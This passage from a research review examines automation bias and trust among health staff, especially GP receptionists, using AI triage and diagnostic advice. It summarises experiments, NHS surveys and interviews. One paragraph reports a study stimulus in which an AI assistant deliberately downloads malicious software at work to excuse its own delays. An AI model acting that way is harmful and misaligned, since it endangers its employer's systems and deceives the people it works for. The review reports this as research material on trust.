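The main reason to expect automation bias in receptionists is that they know less medicine than clinicians and so are less able to recognize a wrong label. No published experiment appears to have tested this by giving receptionists deliberately wrong advice. Researchers have run such experiments with doctors, nurses and students, mostly using medical images. Beginners usually followed wrong advice more often than experts did, but experts followed it too. Part of the gap between the two groups has causes other than deference to the advice.

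### How the experiments work

Researchers collect cases with known answers, often agreed on by a panel of specialists. They attach a suggestion to each case, making some wrong on purpose, and present the suggestions as the output of an AI system, which often does not exist. Participants judge the cases, and the researchers compare their answers with answers given without advice.

Some well-known studies leave out the answers people give without advice, so they cannot show how many errors the advice caused and how many came from hard cases.

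In the experiments on diagnosis described below, 14% to 52% of the suggestions were wrong, depending on the experiment. As in the chatbot study of Indian health workers, this is far more than in real use, which may make mistakes easier to notice. But participants also know that no patient will suffer, so they may take less care than at work.

### Beginners and experts reading scans

The best-known experiment dates from 2023, when most health staff had little experience of AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all graded about 80%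 of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists graded 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

Experience evidently helped, although the experts still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. But the radiologists never read the mammograms without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted. If, for example, the experts working alone would have graded 65% of the 12 difficult mammograms correctly and the beginners 35%, then the wrong suggestions lowered the experts' accuracy by about 20 percentage points and the beginners' by only 15.

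A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, and the AI sometimes flagged a harmless variation. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 when the AI gave a false alarm. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The three groups performed almost equally without AI, so the inexperienced readers' extra errors came from the advice. This is the clearest evidence that experience protects people from wrong advice, though it rests on very few readers.

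In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback also reduced accuracy more among students, by 9.6 percentage points compared with 4.8 for all participants. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points both for students and for participants overall.

Another mammography experiment examined omission errors. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so they erred because they hardly looked at the evidence, rather than because they weighed it and sided with the software.

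### Eardrum pictures and half the right answers lost

The experiment closest to general practice comes from Sweden. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 eardrum pictures to 259 medical students, trainee GPs and GPs. Participants had 30 seconds per picture to choose between an acute ear infection, fluid behind the eardrum and a normal ear. They then saw the same pictures in a new order, with probabilities from an invented AI system that was wrong on three of them.

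Accuracy rose from 64% to 75% across all the pictures but fell from 41% to 25% on the three with wrong advice. The last column below is an estimate from the paper's published scores.

| Clinical experience | Right without advice | Right with wrong advice | Right diagnoses abandoned after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | about 58% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | about 55% |
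| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | about 52% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | about 47% |

Hedman and colleagues conclude that the most experienced doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". This is inconsistent with their data, in which these doctors' accuracy fell by 20 points, more than any other group's. The conclusion seems to be based on an automation bias score of 0.9, which they treat as harmless because it is below 1. The score appears to be the number of right diagnoses that people abandoned divided by the number they kept. A score of 0.9 therefore means that the most experienced doctors abandoned nine right diagnoses for every ten they kept.

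Experience made people somewhat less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis, but it had a larger effect on whether their initial diagnosis was correct. The students had the lowest final accuracy mainly because their initial diagnoses were the least accurate.

These findings rest on only three pictures, all of which the researchers acknowledge were difficult. Some participants would also have changed their diagnosis on a second viewing without any advice. In 44 cases, participants switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one even though the software suggested a wrong one. A group that saw the pictures twice without AI would have shown how much of the switching was ordinary inconsistency.

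### Dermatologists who hardly moved

Specialists can also err in the opposite direction. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 experiment with 223 dermatologists. The dermatologists rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a sliding scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then saw the AI's rating beside their own and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five pictures.

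When a dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. When the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases, or 86%. In the Swedish experiment, the corresponding figures were roughly 51% and 46%. (The counts behind the 51% imply lower final accuracy than the paper reports, so the true figure may be higher.)

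The dermatologists' firmness limited how much they gained from the advice. Their accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to 65%, whereas following every suggestion would have given them 79%. They gave slightly more weight to right advice than to wrong, but on average they moved only about a tenth of the way towards either.

More experienced dermatologists trusted and followed the AI less. They were also less likely to give up a right answer, but they were no more accurate than less experienced dermatologists, with or without the AI. In this experiment, experience seems to have made dermatologists more resistant to advice but not much better at judging it.

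Küper and colleagues compare the dermatologists with members of the public who had sorted paintings by period in an earlier study. The public accepted more of the correct advice but rejected less of the wrong advice. The researchers suggest that the dermatologists' expertise, the higher stakes and their lower trust in the system could all explain this. That is plausible, but because one group assessed possible cancers and the other assessed paintings, the comparison cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task.

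How the researchers collected answers may also explain much of the contrast with Sweden. The dermatologists could keep their first answer by leaving the slider alone, while the Swedish participants had to diagnose every picture afresh. The dermatologists' scoring rule also counted any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, so someone could move towards the right answer without getting credit. Unlike the dermatologists' slider, front-desk software usually makes the AI's answer the easiest one to keep.

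### Nurses accepting and rejecting recommendations

The pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) used a task more like a receptionist's. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short descriptions of patients. Each description came with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model, which participants could accept or reject. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong.

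Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and 84% of the right ones (568 of 680). They could partly tell the two apart, since they made the right choice in 66% of cases, and accepting every recommendation would have been right in only 48%. But they kept accepting wrong recommendations even though the screen showed them after every case whether the AI had been right, which most staff who use AI at work are not shown.

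Choudhury and colleagues did not ask what participants would have decided alone, so the 374 acceptances include cases in which someone would have made the same mistake without the AI. The study also cannot show that nurses are more deferential than dermatologists, because the tasks had almost nothing in common. An online panel company supplied the participants, and nobody checked their professional credentials.

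### Physicians with no relevant knowledge

Two experiments removed the advantage of medical knowledge. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, which the physicians could have discovered because they learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

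In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70% for everyone. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others, and judged it more effective in the first group. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered either way. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others.

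Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among the general public. General medical training apparently gives little protection to someone who knows nothing about the specific case. The physicians' behaviour was partly reasonable, since doctors learn to respect established classifications and they had no other information at the start. But most did not use the evidence against the labels as it accumulated.

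Following the labels also made it harder to see that they were wrong, because a physician who treats nearly all the "highly sensitive" patients rarely sees one recover without the drug. Mistakes in front-desk labels could go unnoticed in a similar way. If a receptionist gives everyone marked "routine" an appointment next week, the practice will hear about the worst failures but may never learn which other patients should have come in sooner.

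### When novices reject good advice

People who know little about a task do not always follow an AI's advice. In an experiment from the early 2020s, reported by Allen and Choudhury in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company solved some technical problems by hand and others with a machine-learning tool. The tool matched each problem to a list of likely solutions from a library of 7,000. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but the workers did not know this.

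Only workers with moderate experience solved significantly more problems with the tool than by hand. Those with ten years or more did about equally well both ways, and those with three years or less did worse with the tool.

Allen and Choudhury explain the pattern by two opposing effects of experience. People's ability to judge advice grows quickly in the early years and then levels off, while experts are more averse to taking advice. People with moderate experience therefore benefit most from a tool, because they can recognise a good suggestion and are still willing to take it.

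The novices' failure is more relevant to receptionists. Novices often set aside problems that the tool had solved correctly. In interviews, they said they could not tell whether a suggestion was right, and that doing the job by hand seemed easier than repairing the damage from a wrong one. Senior workers usually understood the suggestion but felt responsible for what might happen if they ran it. One asked what would happen if a key server went down, and thought an inexperienced colleague "will never think like that".

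The researchers made sure that the right solution was always on the list, so this experiment tested whether people used good advice, not whether they caught bad advice. The evidence about motives is weaker than the main result because it comes from interviews and comparisons between different workers. Still, the novices' reasoning suggests that an uncertain person's response depends on which choice seems safer, which for them was rejecting the tool. A receptionist who can approve a label with one click but must explain any change may feel safer accepting it.

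### Time pressure

Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on software. The usual argument is that it does, because hurried people have less attention to spare. Rosbach and colleagues, who gave pathology experts a 10-second countdown for half of the images in their experiment, cite one earlier study in which time limits increased reliance on automation and another in which they reduced it.

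In an experiment in which experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells, wrong AI advice overturned a correct assessment 19 times in 280 with a countdown and equally often without one. The resulting errors averaged 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with only 19 cases in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance. The experts also gave the AI's figure more weight when they were short of time.

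The same experts were more accurate with AI than without it, including under time pressure. With the countdown, their average error was 15.3 points when they worked alone and 12.2 with AI. Relying more on software when time is short can therefore be sensible if the software is usually better than a rushed human.

The nursing pilot also gave half of its participants a 45-second limit. They accepted 50.5% of wrong recommendations, while the others accepted 49.5%. The two groups read different cases, so this is weak evidence that the limit made no difference.

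A countdown poorly reproduces the pressure of working at a reception desk. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in clinical work usually comes from the number of cases waiting. Receptionists are also interrupted by phone calls and by patients at the counter, so they may return to a half-read form with only the label to remind them what it was about. Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers have mostly linked automation bias to multitasking, though it also occurs when people have only one task. Experiments on multitasking may therefore be a better guide to work at a busy desk than experiments with time limits.

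### From junior clinicians to receptionists

Several researchers conclude that the people who gain most from AI are also the most exposed to its mistakes. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* makes this argument about junior doctors looking for collapsed lungs, as does *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* about people without wound-care qualifications. A review by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong AI output.

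The trend across consultants, junior doctors and students may not extend to receptionists. Even the students in these studies had years of medical education, and none of the studies included anyone with a receptionist's mix of little clinical training and long practical experience, such as the expert knowledge of a practice's patients that comes from working there for 20 years.

Less knowledge makes a receptionist more likely to miss an urgent request even without software, and more likely to defer to a wrong label when she does recognise one. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly marks 100 urgent requests as "routine". A GP working alone would recognise 80 of them as urgent but defers to the label on 12 of those, so 32 patients wait too long. A receptionist working alone would recognise 40 but defers to the label on 20 of those, so 80 patients wait too long.

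The receptionist accepts far more wrong labels than the GP, but automation bias accounts for only 20 of her 80 errors. Teaching her to be more sceptical of the software could correct at most those 20. To avoid the other 60, she would need more clinical knowledge or a clinician to look at the form. A practice that treated all 80 as automation bias would probably spend its money on the wrong training.

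Receptionists may also catch mistakes that a clinician in one of these experiments could not. The Swedish doctors knew only that an 18-month-old had had earache and a cold for three days, and the dermatologists knew nothing about the patient at all. A receptionist may know that a patient lives alone, came out of hospital on Monday or has already phoned twice that morning. This knowledge is less useful for a patient who has just joined the practice, and it can mislead, as when someone who often calls about minor problems has a serious one.

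Authority is the other large difference. Participants in these experiments could reject any suggestion without offending anyone, whereas a receptionist who overrules the software may have to justify it to a doctor. This probably discourages her more from lowering an "urgent" label than from questioning a "routine" one. Few doctors would blame her for asking them to look at a "routine" request that worried her, unless she did so constantly, but she would have much more to answer for if she wrongly lowered an "urgent" label. Receptionists may therefore challenge only the "routine" labels, even where a practice lets them lower "urgent" ones.

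## How general attitudes to AI affect its use by health staff

Long before their practice installs a triage tool, receptionists form opinions about AI from news stories, frustrating customer service chatbots and colleagues' complaints about other software. These opinions could make them too quick to accept or reject the tool's labels. But no study appears to have compared receptionists' survey answers about AI with what they later do with its advice.

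### What NHS staff think of AI

The best recent figures come from the Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026). The charity surveyed 2,027 NHS staff and 8,000 members of the public, mostly in August and September 2025. More than 250 of the staff had administrative or clerical jobs.

| View | NHS staff | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Supports AI for patient care, such as diagnosis | 80% | 54% |
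| Supports AI for administration, such as letters and rotas | 86% | 66% |
| Agrees that AI is safe to use for patient care | 61% | 32% |
| Agrees that AI will make the right decisions about patient care | 58% | 29% |
| Agrees that AI is more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness | 50% | 24% |

These figures mean that at least 22% of staff support AI in patient care without agreeing that its decisions will be right, which is reasonable if they expect to check those decisions. The last row is more worrying, because a receptionist who thinks AI is better than doctors at diagnosis has little reason to ask a doctor about a doubtful label. She may be right about the best current systems, but that doesn't show that the triage tool her practice has bought is better than a doctor.

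The survey had no question about triage at the front desk, which is partly patient care and partly administration. The Health Foundation also does not appear to have published the 2025 answers by role. The survey included about 250 administrative and clerical staff, so results for that group would have a margin of error of roughly six percentage points either way. They would not show receptionists' answers separately, because the group also includes jobs such as medical secretary.

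The Health Foundation's *AI in health care* (2024), the previous year's survey of 1,292 staff, compares roles. Overall, 57% of staff agreed with the statement "I look forward to using AI as part of my job", and 17% disagreed. Administrative and clerical staff, nurses, midwives and health care assistants were less likely to agree than doctors and dentists, 67% of whom agreed, according to Public Finance's *NHS staff generally optimistic about AI’s potential in admin work* (2024). GP partners usually choose a practice's software, so the people who buy a triage tool may be keener on AI than the people who use it all day.

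Looking forward to AI is different from trusting it. A receptionist may think a tool is accurate and still dread it because she expects more work or fewer colleagues. Enthusiasm may also fade with use. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of staff who expected AI to improve care rose from 49% to 57%, but the share who thought existing health technology made care worse rose from 6% to 19%. The Health Foundation suggests that staff can be frustrated with today's technology and still optimistic about AI because the AI question asked about the future.

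### From a general attitude to a single decision

A person's general attitude to AI can differ from their trust in a particular product, and both can differ from their trust in a particular recommendation. For example, a receptionist may dislike AI in general but trust her practice's tool because she has learned that it is good at spotting urgent requests. She may still doubt the tool when it labels a particular form "routine", because she knows the patient rarely complains.

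In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants each make 30 decisions about whether to accept a simulated AI's answer or act on their own. The tasks were checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures, and the AI's accuracy varied by task. People who were more inclined to trust automation started out expecting the AI to be more accurate, and people who expected higher accuracy accepted more of its answers.

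Participants also carried their expectations from one task to the next. For every extra 10 points of accuracy they believed the AI had at the end of one task, they expected 3 or 4 extra points at the start of the next. They learned from its performance, but only about half as fast as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs based on evidence.

For example, a receptionist might start out trusting a tool as much as if she had already seen it get 8 out of 10 labels right. If it then got only 4 of the next 10 right, Bayes' rule would lower her estimate of its accuracy from 80% to 60% (12 out of 20), but if she learned at half speed she would still expect 70%. A receptionist who started out too sceptical would be equally slow to recognise a good tool.

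Distrust could affect whether a general practice adopts a tool, whether a worker uses it, and whether the worker accepts each suggestion. The evidence on adoption comes mainly from interviews. In *Healthcare leaders' experiences of implementing artificial intelligence for medical history-taking and triage*, Siira and colleagues interviewed managers in Swedish primary care. Alamoudi and colleagues summarise the barriers found in that study as professional scepticism, poor organisational readiness, and technical problems such as weak links to patient records. Sites that made progress had involved managers closely, trained their staff, set up networks of experienced users, and kept developing the tool with its supplier. Some of these steps would have improved the tool as well as making it more popular, so the interviews cannot show how much distrust alone held back adoption.

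There is less evidence about whether workers who distrust AI avoid a tool their practice has adopted. The uneven uptake in Welsh and English practices, for instance, had several practical explanations. Receptionists may also have little choice about seeing the label if it appears automatically on every form.

The link between trust and accepting a suggestion has the best support, because experiments such as those by Biswas and Schemmer can measure it directly. Neither studied health staff at work, however. Distrust may also explain some of the ignored alerts in Copenhagen, though nobody has established this.

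Override records would miss most of the effects of distrust. Suppose ten practices receive 1,000 forms each. Four refuse to buy the tool, so 4,000 forms never get a label. Staff at the other six bypass the tool for 1,500 of their 6,000 forms and reject 5% of the labels on the remaining 4,500, or 225 labels. Even if distrust caused all of this, only the 225 rejections would appear as overrides. The records would leave out the most distrustful practices and workers, so staff would look more trusting than they are.

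### When one system's failure counts against another

A receptionist may distrust a new triage tool because a different system failed. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this kind of carry-over, with 3,724 people in the United States. In a typical experiment, participants read that either an algorithm or an employee in one state had miscalculated people's benefits. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another employee, was to make such mistakes in a different state.

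Participants expected the second algorithm to fail more than the second employee. In a nationally representative sample, the average ratings were 4.81 for the algorithm and 4.30 for the employee on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap was similar among people who worked or had trained in technology, and in another experiment it was no smaller among those who scored well on a test of AI knowledge. Teaching receptionists how AI works in general may therefore not stop them from blaming one product for another's mistakes.

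Longoni and colleagues support the explanation that people see algorithms as much alike. When the researchers told participants that each state used different contractors and that the algorithms had little in common, the gap almost disappeared (4.64 for the algorithm and 4.45 for the employee). A practice could tell staff something similar when it introduces a tool, provided that it is true, since two triage products built on the same language model might well share faults.

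Human oversight also removed the gap. Participants rated the likelihood of errors at 5.39 when an algorithm made the final decision and at 4.30 when it only assisted a person who did. This reassurance would be misplaced at a practice where the person approves nearly every label without reading the form.

These experiments measured what people expected of government systems, not whether they followed advice. They also compared a failed algorithm with a failed person rather than with no failure, so they do not show how much hearing of a failure changes expectations. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues that is closer to behaviour at work. People used several algorithms for different prediction tasks, and when one performed badly, they became less willing to use the others, even though the algorithms were unrelated.

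Misconduct by one AI can also worsen attitudes to AIs in general. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about an assistant, either human or AI, that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to excuse its own delays. When the assistant was a named AI, participants thought worse of AIs in general, but when it was a named human, they did not think worse of humans in general. In an earlier version of the experiment, which asked only about chatbot assistants or human assistants as a group, the effect was about the same for both. Sabotage is also very different from an honest mistake about a patient's urgency, so this is weak evidence about triage.

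A few bad mistakes may lower trust in a single AI product for a long time. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that only five answers in which the AI's stated confidence was badly misleading had a lasting effect on trust. When these answers all involved one kind of question, such as mathematics, people's trust in the AI differed between mathematics and trivia, so they evidently made some distinction between what it did well and what it did badly.

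The type of mistake an AI makes also affects how much people trust it. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes experiments in which people concluded too much from AI failures on tasks that humans find easy. A receptionist who sees software mark an obvious emergency "routine" may reasonably stop trusting it with emergencies, but she could be wrong to conclude that it is also bad at sending prescription requests to the right person.

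### Forgiving people more than machines

A double standard may partly explain how people react to software errors. Longoni and colleagues review several experiments in which people relied less on an adviser after seeing it make a mistake. Their reliance fell further if the adviser was an algorithm than if it was human. In one of the studies, this difference disappeared when the algorithm could learn. If the same happens at a reception desk, a receptionist who sees a doctor and a triage tool make the same mistake might go on trusting only the doctor.

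In *No second chance for the machine*, Samell and Spikseth (2025) report from their master's thesis at the Norwegian School of Economics that participants felt more regret when an AI system misdiagnosed them than when a GP did. The summary gives no figures, and the experiment put people in the position of patients, not staff.

However, people do not always judge machines more harshly. Longoni and colleagues also cite studies in which people were less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from a person, and less critical of a company when an algorithm had caused the harm. Someone can blame a machine less because it has no intentions, but still stop relying on it because they have lost confidence in it.

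Distrust of people might push staff towards AI. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia where they would turn for guidance in 30 situations. The choices were an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a friend of their own age, an adult or a priest. Students chose adults most often (35%), followed by AI (28%), and those with less trust in people chose AI more often.

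The study was small and found only an association, so it can't fully support the claim in its title. Its design also produced part of the result, because a student who avoided all three human options had to choose AI or a voice assistant. Still, the idea fits the Indian health worker who stopped asking about her mistakes after a supervisor scolded her. A receptionist who finds the doctors unapproachable may accept a label she doubts because she would rather do that than ask them, and a questionnaire about AI would not reveal that reason.

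### Interviews before and after AI triage

Moschogianis, Darley and colleagues interviewed 10 clinical staff, 6 non-clinical staff and 37 patients from English practices in 2020 and 2021 for *Seven Opportunities for Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care Electronic Visits*. The practices used Patchs for online requests, but the interviews explored AI features that staff had not yet adopted. Brown, one of the researchers, owns shares in Patchs.

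Staff said they knew little about AI, and several could not say in advance what they wanted it to do. Those who could give an example of AI mostly remembered frustrating experiences with customer service chatbots, which made them and the patients warier of AI in health care. This looks like the carry-over that Longoni and colleagues found, but here people reported it themselves and nobody measured whether it changed what they did.

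Some objections were unrelated to chatbots. One GP found it hard to tell which online requests were routine and doubted that software could do better without knowing the patients. Staff were more comfortable if someone would see each request at some point and could catch errors, such as the software sending a clinical problem to reception. But they also hoped that AI would save work, and checking every request would reduce that saving.

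Swedish professionals who had used AI triage raised different concerns. *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage* (Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with eight doctors, three nurses, two psychologists, a counsellor and 12 patients, but no receptionists. The software asked patients questions in a chat, then used a probabilistic model to report their symptoms, urgency and possible diagnoses.

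The professionals' trust depended partly on the patients' answers. They knew that some people skipped questions or lacked the words to describe what was wrong, and that others exaggerated to get seen sooner. One patient said it was easy to feel you had to overstate your problems to get on the priority list. A professional who discounts an "urgent" rating for this reason may have no objection to the software, but a record of overrides would not distinguish this from distrust of the software.

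They also thought that professionals needed long experience to avoid trusting the software blindly. But experience could also make professionals trust their own habits blindly, and one described doctors who settle on a diagnosis too quickly and do what they usually do. Together the two interview studies suggest that general impressions matter most before people use a tool, and the tool's own strengths and weaknesses matter more afterwards. That would fit the Biswas experiment, but the interview studies differed in country, software and type of staff as well as in experience with AI.

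### Fear of losing one's job

In 2024, 44% of NHS staff expected AI mostly to improve health care jobs and 43% expected it mostly to threaten jobs and professional status, according to the Health Foundation. The published text does not break these answers down by role, so it is unclear whether receptionists worry more than doctors.

Few of the staff Moschogianis and colleagues interviewed were seriously worried about losing their jobs, and patients raised the possibility more readily. But those interviews took place before ChatGPT, when AI that could answer a practice's telephone seemed much further off. Some doctors are worried now. In *Artificial intelligence in general practice in Germany*, a survey of GPs, one wrote that AI would make doctors obsolete, while another expected it to improve doctors' decisions without replacing them.

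A receptionist has more obvious grounds for concern than a GP, because companies sell triage tools partly as a way to reduce her work. She might look for mistakes to prove that the practice still needs her, which would catch some wrong labels but might also lead her to reject correct ones. Or she might accept every label to avoid seeming obstructive. None of these studies tested either possibility. If a practice uses the number of overrides to judge whether it can manage with fewer receptionists, it gives staff a reason to change labels that is unrelated to patients.

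### Patients who distrust the software

Receptionists also have to deal with patients' attitudes to AI. In 2024, 73% of the public wanted to know if AI had helped to choose their treatment, and 54% wanted to know if it had written an appointment letter. The drawback they chose most often, at 30%, was that staff would not question an AI decision even if it was wrong, which is a fair description of automation bias. A patient who asks at the desk whether anyone has checked the label deserves a true answer, but a receptionist who approves labels with one click may not be able to give a reassuring one.

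Such questions may be more common in poorer areas. In the 2025 survey, only 22% of people in the lowest of six socioeconomic groups, which includes casual workers and people who depend on state benefits, thought AI would improve care, while 28% thought it would make care worse. Receptionists in these areas may have to spend more time defending the tool, so it may save them less time.

Most of the patients studied by Moschogianis and colleagues accepted AI as long as they got help quickly and staff stayed involved. All of these patients had already used the online system, so the study probably missed the people most likely to object. One English receptionist in the same study said patients might "go back to the phones" if AI became involved. Staff who overestimate patients' distrust could hold back a useful tool.

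Too much trust among patients causes problems as well. Primary care professionals worry that patients will have unrealistic expectations and trust AI's opinion over a professional's, according to the review *Perceptions of, Barriers to, and Facilitators of the Use of AI*. A Swedish professional told Steerling and colleagues that software could convince patients they had a particular illness, and that this belief was then difficult to correct. A patient who has seen the word "urgent" on a screen may not accept a receptionist's decision to offer an appointment next week instead. The receptionist might leave an incorrect label unchanged to avoid an argument, whatever she thinks of AI.

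### Whether more trust is the remedy

If distrust leads staff to reject good advice, raising their trust could help overall, but it would also make them accept more bad advice. In the invented example below, a triage tool gives each of 1,000 requests one of two labels and labels 900 of them correctly. A receptionist at first accepts 80% of the correct labels and 50% of the wrong ones. The table compares two ways training might change her decisions.

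| | Right labels accepted (of 900) | Wrong labels accepted (of 100) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 720 | 50 | 770 |
| Training makes her trust every label more | 810 | 60 | 850 |
| Training helps her tell right labels from wrong ones | 810 | 40 | 870 |

Greater trust alone produces 80 more correct decisions, because the software is usually right. This is the best argument for encouraging sceptical staff to trust it. The receptionist rejects 90 fewer right labels but also accepts 10 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong label does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, patients are worse off on average. That could easily happen if the extra wrong labels hide emergencies and the extra right ones mostly spare the practice unnecessary same-day appointments.

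The example assumes that trust raises acceptance of right and wrong labels by the same number of points, which may not be true of real staff. The small effects that Schemmer and colleagues found at least point in that direction. Biswas and colleagues found that people relied on the AI according to how accurate they believed it was, not its actual accuracy. Neither experiment tried to raise trust and then measure the result. Researchers could do so by giving some practices a talk on the benefits of AI and others a session on the tool's known mistakes, then comparing how often staff accept right and wrong labels.

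Encouraging staff to trust an AI tool makes most sense when their distrust has nothing to do with that tool. A receptionist who avoids a well-tested triage system because of a bad experience with an energy company's chatbot would probably benefit from learning how the two differ. Raising her trust is harder to justify if she has seen the triage system make mistakes, because her doubts may help her catch the next one. A campaign aimed at all NHS staff would also reach the 58% who agree that AI will make the right decisions, some of whom may already accept too much of its advice.

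## What the system shows: explanations, uncertainty and silence

A practice that wants its receptionists to catch more mistakes can change what the software shows them instead of trying to change their attitudes. The software could give reasons for a label, show its confidence level, omit the label when confidence is low, or describe the request without recommending an action. Methods like these have a mixed record. Raees and Papangelis counted seven experiments in their review in which the method tested improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made reliance worse and six with no clear effect.

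An invented example shows how the methods differ. A 58-year-old man asks for more indigestion tablets on an online form. He adds that the pain now comes on when he climbs the stairs and spreads to his jaw. Those details suggest a heart problem, but the software labels the form "routine".

### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help people reject advice that is based on bad reasons. If the receptionist's screen lists "repeat prescription" and "indigestion" as the reasons for "routine", she could notice that the list leaves out what the form says about the stairs and the jaw. But she has to know that those details matter, and if she knows that, she might have spotted the problem from the form alone.

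Even clinicians can miss a visibly flawed explanation for an AI recommendation. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Without AI, they correctly diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure about 73% of the time. A machine-learning model then rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the model. When the model was reasonably accurate, it raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them.

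The researchers also built models with deliberate biases. One rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, although the heatmap showed that the model had relied on areas outside the lungs.

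Explanations have added little in other experiments with doctors. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that AI advice influenced the drug doses chosen by 86 intensive-care doctors, but had no greater influence when it came with a simple explanation.

The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match whether the explanations had influenced them. Asking receptionists whether they like a tool's explanations would therefore not show whether the explanations work. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which AI raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

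Explanations can also make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues found this in an experiment cited in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024). One likely reason is that an answer looks better considered when it comes with reasons. Reading an explanation also takes time, which may leave people less time to look at the evidence.

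In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had 12 ward managers or deputies and four nurses wear eye-tracking glasses while using a prototype that applied fixed rules to suggest six changes to a nurses' shift plan. When a short reason appeared under each suggestion, the typical share of time they spent looking at the plan itself fell from 71% to 64%. They accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions with or without reasons. Planning shifts is administrative work, so it is closer to a receptionist's job than reading X-rays is. A receptionist who is shown the software's reasons might likewise spend less time reading the patient's own words.

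Some favourable results come from experiments that could not have detected this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so anything that made people accept more advice would have improved accuracy.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that an explanation of a complex model's output may not match what the model computed, because such explanations often come from a second, simpler model or from estimates of which inputs mattered. They would rather have experts verify the model's outputs. A triage tool with fixed rules avoids this mismatch because it can show the rule that produced the label.

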